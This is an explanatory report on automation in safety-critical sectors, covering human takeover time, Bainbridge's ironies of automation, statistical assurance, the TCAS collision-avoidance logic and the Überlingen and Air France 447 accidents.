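# Safety-critical automation in aviation, cars, finance and medicine: where algorithms decide in place of people

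## What is automated in the four sectors, and how much time people have

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause very large losses. Examples include aircraft controls, car brakes, stock exchanges and pacemakers. People once made nearly every decision in these systems: pilots held the altitude, drivers pressed the brake, dealers took orders by telephone and doctors read scans. Software now makes many of these decisions, sometimes because it is more accurate and sometimes because a person could not decide quickly enough. The sectors differ in who can still overrule the software, how long that person has to do it, and what evidence anyone gathered beforehand.

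### Aircraft and cars

In cruise, an airliner's autopilot holds the altitude assigned by air traffic control. For hours, it repeatedly measures the altitude, compares it with the assigned value and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. A system that measures, decides and acts without waiting for a person is called a closed loop. Autoland systems also work this way, all the way to touchdown. They follow radio beams from the runway, and crews use them mainly when fog is too thick to land by eye.

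Altitude hold began as a convenience for the crew, but it is now a legal requirement at the altitudes where most jets cruise, because regulators have based the spacing of traffic on it. Aircraft above flight level 290 (about 29,000 feet) used to stay at least 2,000 feet apart vertically, a margin set for older instruments. The US Federal Aviation Administration set the terms for halving this distance in *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum Operations* (1997), on the grounds that modern equipment navigates and controls altitude more precisely. The change raises the number of usable levels between flight levels 290 and 410 from seven to thirteen.

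To fly with the reduced spacing, aircraft must carry the automation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires two independent systems for measuring altitude and at least one automatic altitude control system, which must hold the aircraft within 65 feet of its level in straight flight and calm air. An unofficial copy of the rule at CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, still has the requirement. Pilots should review the automatic altitude-keeping device before they enter the airspace, according to international guidance reproduced in Code7700's *Do you need an LOA/OpSpec to operate in RVSM airspace?* Under the FAA's *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019), operators must also evaluate every alteration, including software updates, for its effect on altitude-keeping. A pilot can hold a level by hand for a while, but returning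 to the old spacing would now remove six of the airspace's thirteen levels.

Cars have come to depend on software more recently. In automatic emergency braking (AEB), sensors monitor the road ahead, and the system applies the brakes if a crash is close and the driver has not done so. According to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA expected a compulsory standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The standard covers all new light vehicles, with a deadline of September 2029. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended it in places.

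In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to meet its rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB). AEB is already standard on almost all light vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but many of these systems can't do everything the rule requires. They must work at up to 90 miles an hour, and in preliminary tests model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light.

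Automatic braking can also be dangerous when it activates without cause. *NHTSA*, a report in the truckers' magazine Land Line, describes an investigation, open since May 2023, into Freightliner trucks that braked for obstacles that did not exist. There were 18 complaints, and some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. A false alarm would only be a nuisance if the driver had to approve the braking, but because the system brakes on its own, it can leave a truck stationary in moving traffic.

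Driverless taxis automate the whole task of driving. Waymo, Google's sister company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Earlier in 2026, the company reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week across all its markets, now 15, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Every such service has an operating domain, the places, weather and speeds for which its makers designed it and regulators approved it. Regulators can shrink this domain. California barred Waymo's cars from its motorways in November 2026 after two incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone, and the company then suspended motorway rides everywhere,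 according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

### Markets and medical devices

In algorithmic trading, a program chooses the timing, price or size of orders. Nobody publishes a reliable figure for its share of trading worldwide, and any estimate depends on what is counted. An older study by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, covered 100 actively traded stocks in nine countries. According to WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*, the study attributed about 60 percent of orders but only 22 percent of the value traded to high-frequency traders, the fastest kind of algorithmic trader. These traders place many orders that never become trades.

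India offers more recent figures. NSE's *Market Pulse* (2026) ranks the National Stock Exchange first in the world by derivatives contracts traded, with 51.3 percent of the contracts in equity futures and options in the year to March 2026. In the year to March 2025, algorithms made nearly 70 percent of the exchange's futures and options trades and 54 percent of its trades in ordinary shares, where their part had been below half until two years before. These figures come from *Algos Take Over* on NiftyTrader, a trading site that cites the exchange's data. The site is a weak source, though other data from the exchange point the same way. Mampatta (2026), in *On the way out?*, reports that systems operated by dealers fell from over 60 percent of share turnover to about 25 percent in eleven years, but some of that business went to people trading on their phones rather than to algorithms. A better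 sign of speed is colocation, in which a trading firm places its computers beside the exchange's own to shorten the signal's path. Colocated machines accounted for a record 43.4 percent of share turnover in the first months of the financial year that began in April 2026, according to TradingQnA's summary, *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026).

In medicine, the closest thing to a full count is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of authorised devices that use AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and found none built on generative AI. Radiology accounts for 76 percent of the listed devices, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years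 of FDA AI device approvals* found that growth was concentrated in specialties that work from images.

The growth is recent. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted ten authorisations in the first ten years after 1995 and 253 in 2024. It also found that 96 percent of the devices then on the list had come through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the list is not comprehensive. The agency finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The number of authorisations also does not measure use, because a hospital may run one of these programs on every scan or not at all.

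### Fixed rules, learned components and the role left to people

These examples use two kinds of software. Altitude hold follows fixed rules. Engineers wrote down how the controls should move for a given error, and a reviewer can check the code against that requirement. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency told Asian and Pacific regulators in a September 2026 paper that nobody can separate a machine-learning model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it, and that written requirements may not describe that behaviour fully (EASA, 2026). A change in operating conditions can then degrade performance even if the code stays the same.

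Many systems combine fixed rules with learned components. An emergency braking system may use a learned component to recognise a pedestrian and a fixed rule to decide when to brake. Driverless cars rely far more heavily on learned components. In trading, many programs still follow handwritten rules, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (Abbas, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of AI content in patent applications for algorithmic trading rose from 19 percent in 2017 to over 50 percent in each year since 2020. Patents show what firms are trying to invent and protect, which may differ from the systems they trade with today. ESMA considered the use of AI extensive enough to cover in a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading for national regulators, which also deals with pre-trade controls and testing (ESMA, 2026).

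Systems also differ in what the person does. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when a radiologist reads a scan that a program has flagged and signs the report. A human supervisor watches a system that acts by itself and may step in, as pilots do with an autopilot. In some systems, people have no part at the moment of action, like a passenger in a driverless taxi or a trader whose program has already sent the order.

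Whether software follows fixed rules or learns from data is separate from whether a person has a role in its decisions. Most trading programs ran on fixed rules with no human role long before they used machine learning, while in medicine a doctor can approve every output of a learned component. How much the human role protects anybody also depends on how much time the person has.

### How long a person has

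The time budget is the time between the warning and the point when it is too late to act. It varies by a factor of billions across the four sectors. The figures below are orders of magnitude for typical cases.

| Decision | Software | Human role when it acts | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an order in a race between trading firms | Mostly fixed rules, some learned components | None | Microseconds to milliseconds |
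| Emergency braking | Often learned recognition with a fixed braking rule | None, if the driver has not already braked | About one or two seconds |
| Steering a driverless taxi through traffic | Largely learned components | None in the car | Fractions of a second to several seconds |
| Holding altitude in reduced-separation airspace | Fixed rules | Supervisor | Tens of seconds to minutes |
| Flagging a suspicious scan | Learned components | Approver | Minutes to hours |

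A person waiting for a light to come on, finger on the button, needs about a quarter of a second to press it. A driver who is not expecting trouble takes longer, often more than a second, to see a hazard, understand it and move a foot to the brake. At 90 miles an hour a car covers 132 feet a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half travels nearly 200 feet before the brakes begin to work. A trading program that needs ten microseconds for each decision can make 25,000 decisions in a quarter of a second, and trading firms do compete over microseconds.

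This is why a person cannot supervise such a decision. Supervision requires someone to perceive what the system is doing, judge it and act while they can still change the result. If a decision is over before a person can perceive it, they can only set limits beforehand, study the record afterwards or switch the program off to prevent further decisions. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said of AI agents in finance that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was unlikely to be realistic (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*).

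Altitude deviations leave more time to respond. An aircraft that leaves its level at 1,500 feet a minute takes 40 seconds to reach the next one, and a crew watching the instruments can do a good deal in that time. But a person who has watched a machine work properly for hours is less ready to act. Takeover time is the time that person needs to regain effective control after the automation asks for it or stops. In experiments with drivers, it was a matter of seconds even for simple tasks. Supervision is possible only where the time budget exceeds the takeover time. Engineers have argued about a short paper on why takeover is slow, and sometimes done badly, ever since it was published.

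### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote that designers consider operators unreliable and try to automate them out of the system. The designer's own errors then become a major source of trouble, and operators keep whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. Those tasks include taking over at the worst moments, when something has gone wrong that the automation was not built for.

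The operator's job in such a plant is to watch the automation and take over if it fails. This makes the operator the fallback, the person or system that does the task when the automation cannot.

Taking over from automation requires manual and cognitive skills, and both fade. An experienced operator can adjust a process with few actions and bring the output smoothly to its new value, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing back and forth. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Yet when operators have to step in, the plant is probably behaving abnormally, so they need more skill and less other work than usual.

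Knowledge decays in the same way, because people more easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone called to an emergency does not have that time and must take the first actions with very little information.

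Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Management may make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that operators cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, because it was installed to decide faster, and on more variables, than they can. They can only judge in general terms whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to assess them.

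Automation can hide a fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak or a failing part holds the readings steady, so operators may not see the trend until they can no longer control the process. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way.

Her remedies depend on how much time people have to respond. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the system should do it automatically. Failures that unfold within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When failures are somewhat slower, operators can use responses they have practised on realistic simulators until no thought is needed. To maintain their skills, she proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She called it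 perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on training.

*Ironies of Automation* reports no experiment of its own, and the half-hour limit comes from laboratory tasks duller than work in a modern cockpit. The paper also does not show that automation makes plants more dangerous overall. An automated system can leave its operator with a hopeless task once a decade and still have fewer accidents than the manual system it replaced. Bainbridge did establish a narrower point, that a safety argument cannot list "the operator will take over" as a protection while assuming that operators are the same as they were before automation. It is also not obvious that training, procedures, design and more automation, the field's main remedies, solve the problem. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human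 factors'*, extend to them Bainbridge's sense of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse. Bainbridge had seen part of this when she remarked that it was odd to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

Skill decay is the loss of a manual or diagnostic skill that people no longer practise because of automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. The two can occur separately. A doctor whose skills are intact may accept a wrong answer because the program has been right all week, and a pilot who completely distrusts the autopilot may still be out of practice at flying without it. But each makes the other worse, since people who stop checking get no practice at it.

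### Evidence given beforehand, and the rule of three

If people cannot catch a system's errors in time, the case for it has to rest more heavily on evidence gathered before it went into service. Assurance is the evidence and argument, given before and during use, that a system is safe enough. A safety case sets these out in a structured document for a stated use. EASA ties the amount of evidence to how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need qualification if unverified outputs go into safety-related work.

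Safety targets for the most serious failures are often numerical. In certifying large airliners, the usual target for a failure that would be catastrophic is no more than one per billion flight hours. The natural way to prove that a system meets this target would be to run it and count the failures. The rule of three shows how low a failure rate this method can establish.

Suppose failures arrive at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then

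P(no failures) = e^(−λn).

Now suppose that a test of n hours has ended with no failures. The true rate need not be zero, since a system with a small λ would often pass. To find how large λ could be, look for the rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, so λ ≈ 3/n.

After n hours without a failure, statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. For instance, after 1,000 hours without a failure, we can rule out a rate above three per thousand hours with 95 percent confidence, but we can't rule out a lower rate.

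For an airliner, the upper bound on the failure rate, 3/n, must come down to one per billion hours, which requires n = 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Road deaths are more frequent, so the test is more feasible. The US rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car is no worse than that takes n = 3 ÷ (1.2/100,000,000), or 250 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the constant rises from 3 to about 4.7 and the required distance to roughly 395 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as the average would probably fail the zero-death test, since its chance of driving 250 million miles without a death is about 22 percent. For a car exactly as safe as the average, the chance is only 5 percent.

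Driverless fleets can now reach distances like these. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The mileage alone proves nothing about deaths, because the 3/n bound holds only if there have been none. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it mixes city streets with rural roads and motorways. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts injuries as well as deaths, because injuries are common enough to measure. The formula also assumes that the system doesn't change, but a driverless fleet runs many versions of its software over several years, and miles driven by an old version are strictly evidence only about that version.

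Aviation avoids a thousand years of testing by calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has two channels for some function and loses the function only if both fail in the same hour. If each fails about 3.2 times in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Showing that one channel meets its rate takes about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure, which is feasible. But the calculation holds only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables a system and its backup together. If only one channel failure in a thousand is of that kind, the function fails about 30 times as often as the target allows. For example, two computers running the same faulty program can fail together, and testing either one alone cannot measure how often that will happen.

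## Aircraft collision warnings that pilots must obey

Two airliners converging at cruising altitude may have about 35 seconds between an order to climb or descend and the moment they meet. A pilot can move the controls in that time, but rarely has long enough to find the other aircraft, judge its path and agree with its crew on who climbs and who descends. Software therefore makes this decision, and the pilot's job is to carry it out. Most airliners use TCAS II, the more capable form of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which follows fixed rules.

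Work on collision warning systems sped up after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, according to the FAA's booklet on version 7.1 of TCAS II. Designs from the late 1960s worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would raise so many false alarms in busy airspace that crews would stop trusting them. Congress made the equipment compulsory after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986. By the end of 1993, every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats had to carry it in US airspace.

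### From interrogation to order

TCAS II sends a radio signal about once a second to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that also answer air traffic control's radar. The delay before each reply gives the distance, the reply usually contains the altitude, and successive replies show how fast the gap is closing. The system cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

It then estimates the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau:

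τ = distance ÷ closing speed.

Tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed, so two jets 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 48 seconds. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, that is the threshold for a traffic advisory. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft but keep to their assigned path. At 35 seconds, or 8.75 nautical miles, they get a resolution advisory, an order to change or limit their vertical speed. Both alerts also require the aircraft to be close in altitude, or about to be. When one aircraft slowly overtakes another, tau can stay large even at close range, so the designers also set a distance that triggers the alert regardless of tau.

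To choose between ordering a climb and a descent, TCAS II projects the paths of both aircraft to their closest approach under each option. It normally picks the direction that gives more separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so (600 feet at most cruising altitudes). If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the first to choose "up" sends a message that restricts the other to "down". If both choose the same direction at once, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

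For the projections, the designers also assumed that a pilot responds to a first order within 5 seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. They allowed only 2.5 seconds for the pilot to respond if the system later strengthens or reverses the order. A pilot in level flight who starts after 5 seconds will have moved the aircraft about 710 feet by the end of the 35 seconds. A pilot who starts after 15 seconds will have moved it only about 460 feet, so the other aircraft must make up the rest of the 600 feet.

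The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would make near mid-air collisions less than a tenth as common, though it would also cause a few new ones. The benefit depends on pilots responding as the designers assumed.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 approached each other at right angles near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 feet and carried TCAS II. The Boeing was a cargo flight with two pilots, and the Tupolev was a charter flight from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The timings below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

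| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS order to descend | TCAS order to climb, as the pilot starts to descend | |
| 21:34:58 | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down | | |
| 21:34:59 | | Copilot points out the order to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
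| 21:35:02 | | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 21:35:03 | | Crew acknowledge the instruction | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:05 | | Pilot pushes forward again | |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS order to descend faster | | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew report a "TCAS descent" | | Misses the report |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS order to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

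All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot, who twice pointed out the order to climb, had no official function on the flight. The controller had also told the crew that the traffic was to their right, when it was to their left.

The controller was working at two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a fallback mode that lacked the visual warning that would have shown him the conflict. He was also occupied with a late arrival at another airport. By the time he noticed the two aircraft, he could no longer keep them the required distance apart. Even so, BFU concluded that his instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The opposite manoeuvres ordered by TCAS were also designed to separate the aircraft, but they collided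 because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

### Obeying the system over the controller

The Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow. The BFU found that the international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the operators' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. National regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

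IATA, the airlines' trade association, now explicitly tells pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control. The FAA's booklet has the same rule, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the flight or the crew has definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it.

The case for the rule rests on coordination. TCAS II gives two aircraft opposite orders and updates the exchange every second. The controller at Überlingen needed almost eight seconds to speak his first instruction, and he could not know what the system had ordered. A controller may know far more than the software about where everyone is going, but if crews may choose between the two, neither crew can know which one the other will follow. Pilots therefore have to obey the system even when the controller's instruction would have worked by itself.

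Once a crew reports that it is following an order, US controllers must not contradict the order, and they are no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft separated from others until the encounter is over. This works only if controllers hear the report. The Boeing's crew reported 23 seconds after the first order, and a call from another aircraft overlapped the report.

Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.0 could reverse an order between two equipped aircraft, but its reversal logic was weak when both were climbing or descending close together and only one pilot was complying. Version 7.1, whose standard dates from June 2008, detects this "vertical chase" and can send the complying aircraft the other way. It can do this only once in a coordinated encounter, and the crew must then reverse its manoeuvre within 2.5 seconds.

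### How often pilots comply

The best evidence on compliance comes from radar recordings over the busiest part of Europe. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 first orders that lasted at least eight seconds, taken from a year of data covering nine million flight hours, and found that many crews had not followed them correctly. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) reports that crews followed only 38 percent of orders and either ignored or flew the wrong way in response to 58 percent. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 percent.

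The eight-second test is strict, because a pilot who reacts after exactly 5 seconds needs another 3.1 to bring a level aircraft to 1,500 feet a minute, and narrowly fails. The radar picture was also updated only every four seconds. Compliance was much better at 12 seconds, but crews were still flying almost a third of the orders incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski tried a second method that allowed for reaction time and acceleration, and still found that crews often mishandled orders to climb or descend, regardless of how long the orders lasted. When crews did comply, the aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance.

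Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, in which crews had not followed 15 percent of orders and had responded to 6 percent in the opposite direction. The main reason for not following an order was that the crew could see the other aircraft. That can be a good reason, but at night or in heavy traffic a crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

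The radar study didn't investigate why crews failed to comply, but one likely cause is lack of practice. The study recorded 1,256 first orders, or one for every 7,200 flight hours, so a pilot flying 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend simulator practice, as Bainbridge did, and say it should be regular and unannounced. Clearer orders also help. Some pilots had responded to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly, so version 7.1 replaced that order with "level off, level off".

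### ACAS X and decisions computed in advance

Engineers added many special cases to the logic of TCAS II as they found encounters that the earlier rules handled badly. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a different method that Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA. The standards body RTCA published a standard for the airliner version in 2018.

The designers no longer write down when to climb. They describe an encounter with a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally and any order already in force. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each situation that could follow a second later. The designers also assign costs, with a very high one for a near collision and small ones for giving an order or reversing it. A computer then finds the cheapest action in every situation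 by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the closest approach:

J(s) = min over a of [C(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) J(s′)].

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s, C(s,a) is the immediate cost of action a, and the sum weights the cost of each possible next situation s′ by its probability. If a collision costs 1, an order costs 0.001 and no other costs matter, an order is worth giving only if it reduces the chance of a collision by more than one in a thousand. The computer stores the results in a large table before the aircraft flies. In flight, ACAS X looks up the costs for the situations that are likely given its sensor readings and picks the action with the lowest average cost.

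This approach can account for uncertainty that is hard to cover with handwritten rules, and engineers can change the balance between false and late alarms by adjusting a penalty and rerunning the calculation. They can also drop the assumption that pilots respond perfectly. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) included uncertain pilot responses in the calculation.

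But a reviewer can no longer compare each decision with a rule that somebody wrote. The table is the best answer only for the model and penalties that the designers chose, and a mistake in either can affect entries that nobody thinks to inspect. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin and colleagues (2015) proved when an order is safe under stated assumptions, and found cases where an early version of ACAS X gave orders that conflicted with their results. A computer calculates the table from a model, so it is not learned in the usual sense, but it is as hard to review line by line as a learned component.

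### Verifying the neural networks

ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. The table for an early prototype took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in a few megabytes. Testing the networks on examples could not show what they would do with inputs that fell between those examples.

Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove properties of the networks for every input in a given range, for example that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. Each network has 300 units that either pass on a positive number or output zero, so checking each on-off combination separately could mean 2^300 cases. Reluplex leaves most units undecided and splits a case in two only when the proof requires it. It proved many of the properties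 and found inputs that violated others, although some proofs took hours. The networks are now a standard benchmark in an annual competition, where the leading tools prove or disprove most of these properties in seconds.

A proof about a single output still doesn't show that two aircraft will miss each other, because each order changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole sequence of orders. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder flying straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. Their results apply to the prototype networks, not the systems in service, but they show why certifying learned components, for which Europe has proposed rules, must cover more than the network itself.

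### Where the orders stop: Washington, 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Washington's Reagan airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The collision happened at about 300 feet, and TCAS II gives no orders below about 1,000 feet. An order to descend could be fatal so close to the ground, and aircraft around an airport routinely come close enough to trigger false alarms. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the impact, but they still had to find the helicopter in the dark and decide what to do.

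The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found systemic failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The probable cause statement begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, as quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The contributing factors in AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* include a blocked radio transmission, an Army crew flying above the route's altitude limit, and the limitations of both aircraft's collision-avoidance systems.

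Extending TCAS II's orders down to the ground would not have solved the problem. The route's ceiling was 200 feet, and the NTSB warned in its urgent recommendations of March 2025 that a helicopter at that height could have as little as 75 feet of vertical separation from an aircraft approaching runway 33. Even in the lowest band where it gives orders, TCAS II is designed to provide 300 feet, so on this route it would have raised alarms about flights that were following the rules. The NTSB asked the FAA to ban helicopters from the area when that runway was in use and to find them another route.

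The final recommendations, 50 by AIN's count, also include better warnings. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* lists ADS-B In first. This equipment receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can show them to the crew. It could help pilots find traffic earlier if the other aircraft is broadcasting. But a traffic display alone doesn't show either crew which way to go, so at low altitude they would still have to decide for themselves.

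## Two aviation failures in which the automation stopped

An autopilot disconnects when its sensors disagree too much, because acting on a wrong reading could do more harm than stopping. Some air traffic control computers shut down for the same reason. People then have to take over, as they did in two failures of systems that followed fixed rules. On an Air France flight in 2009, the pilots had about four minutes and never understood what the aircraft was doing. When a UK air traffic control system failed in 2023, the staff had hours but could do only a small part of its work by hand.

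### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, the Airbus A330 was over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, on autopilot. The captain had handed over to a relief copilot and left the cockpit. The copilot in the right seat was flying, and the one in the left seat was monitoring.

Jets measure their airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow and register its pressure. The A330 has three so it can cope if one fails, but the same weather can block them all. Ice crystals probably did so at 2:10:05, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigators. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control.

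Without reliable airspeed readings, the A330's computers also switched the flight controls to a backup mode called alternate law. Normally the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, but alternate law lacks this protection. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, known as the angle of attack, and loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose.

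The pilot in the right seat took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved his stick left and back. Within about ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, from about 2.5 degrees in cruise, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, mentioned alternate law and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

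At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying set maximum thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled and dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. The captain had returned to the cockpit moments before. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, the warning started again. The crew never recovered from the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

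### What the crew could have known

Readers of the report already know that the aircraft stalled, but the crew had to work this out at night from instruments they had good reason to doubt.

The crew knew that the speed readings had failed, and the monitoring pilot said so within 11 seconds. The procedure for this is to set a known nose angle and thrust that will keep the speed safe without the instrument. Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable speeds in a simulator within the previous six months, but BEA found that the crew did not connect the situation with the procedure. The altimeter also showed the climb, and the monitoring pilot read it correctly. The speed on his display was right again after 29 seconds. About a minute after the disconnection, all three speed readings matched and the stall warning was sounding.

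Other facts became clear only from the flight recorders. The pilots could not know that the speed readings would soon return, or which display to believe when one recovered about half a minute before the others. They had no instrument that showed the angle of attack. The stall warning had also sounded briefly twice just after the speed readings failed, so they may have taken the later warning for another symptom of the same fault. The captain had the least information, because he had missed the whole climb and the warning stopped within seconds of his return.

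Limited training is one explanation for the crew's actions. BEA's records show that the captain had once practised a stall at 33,000 feet and studied flight at 35,000 feet, where the thin air leaves a narrower range of safe speeds. The left-seat copilot's records list neither exercise, and the captain was out of the cockpit for the first minute and a half. Long-haul pilots also get little practice flying by hand. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes each time, he had less than three hours of practice, probably none of it at cruising altitude.

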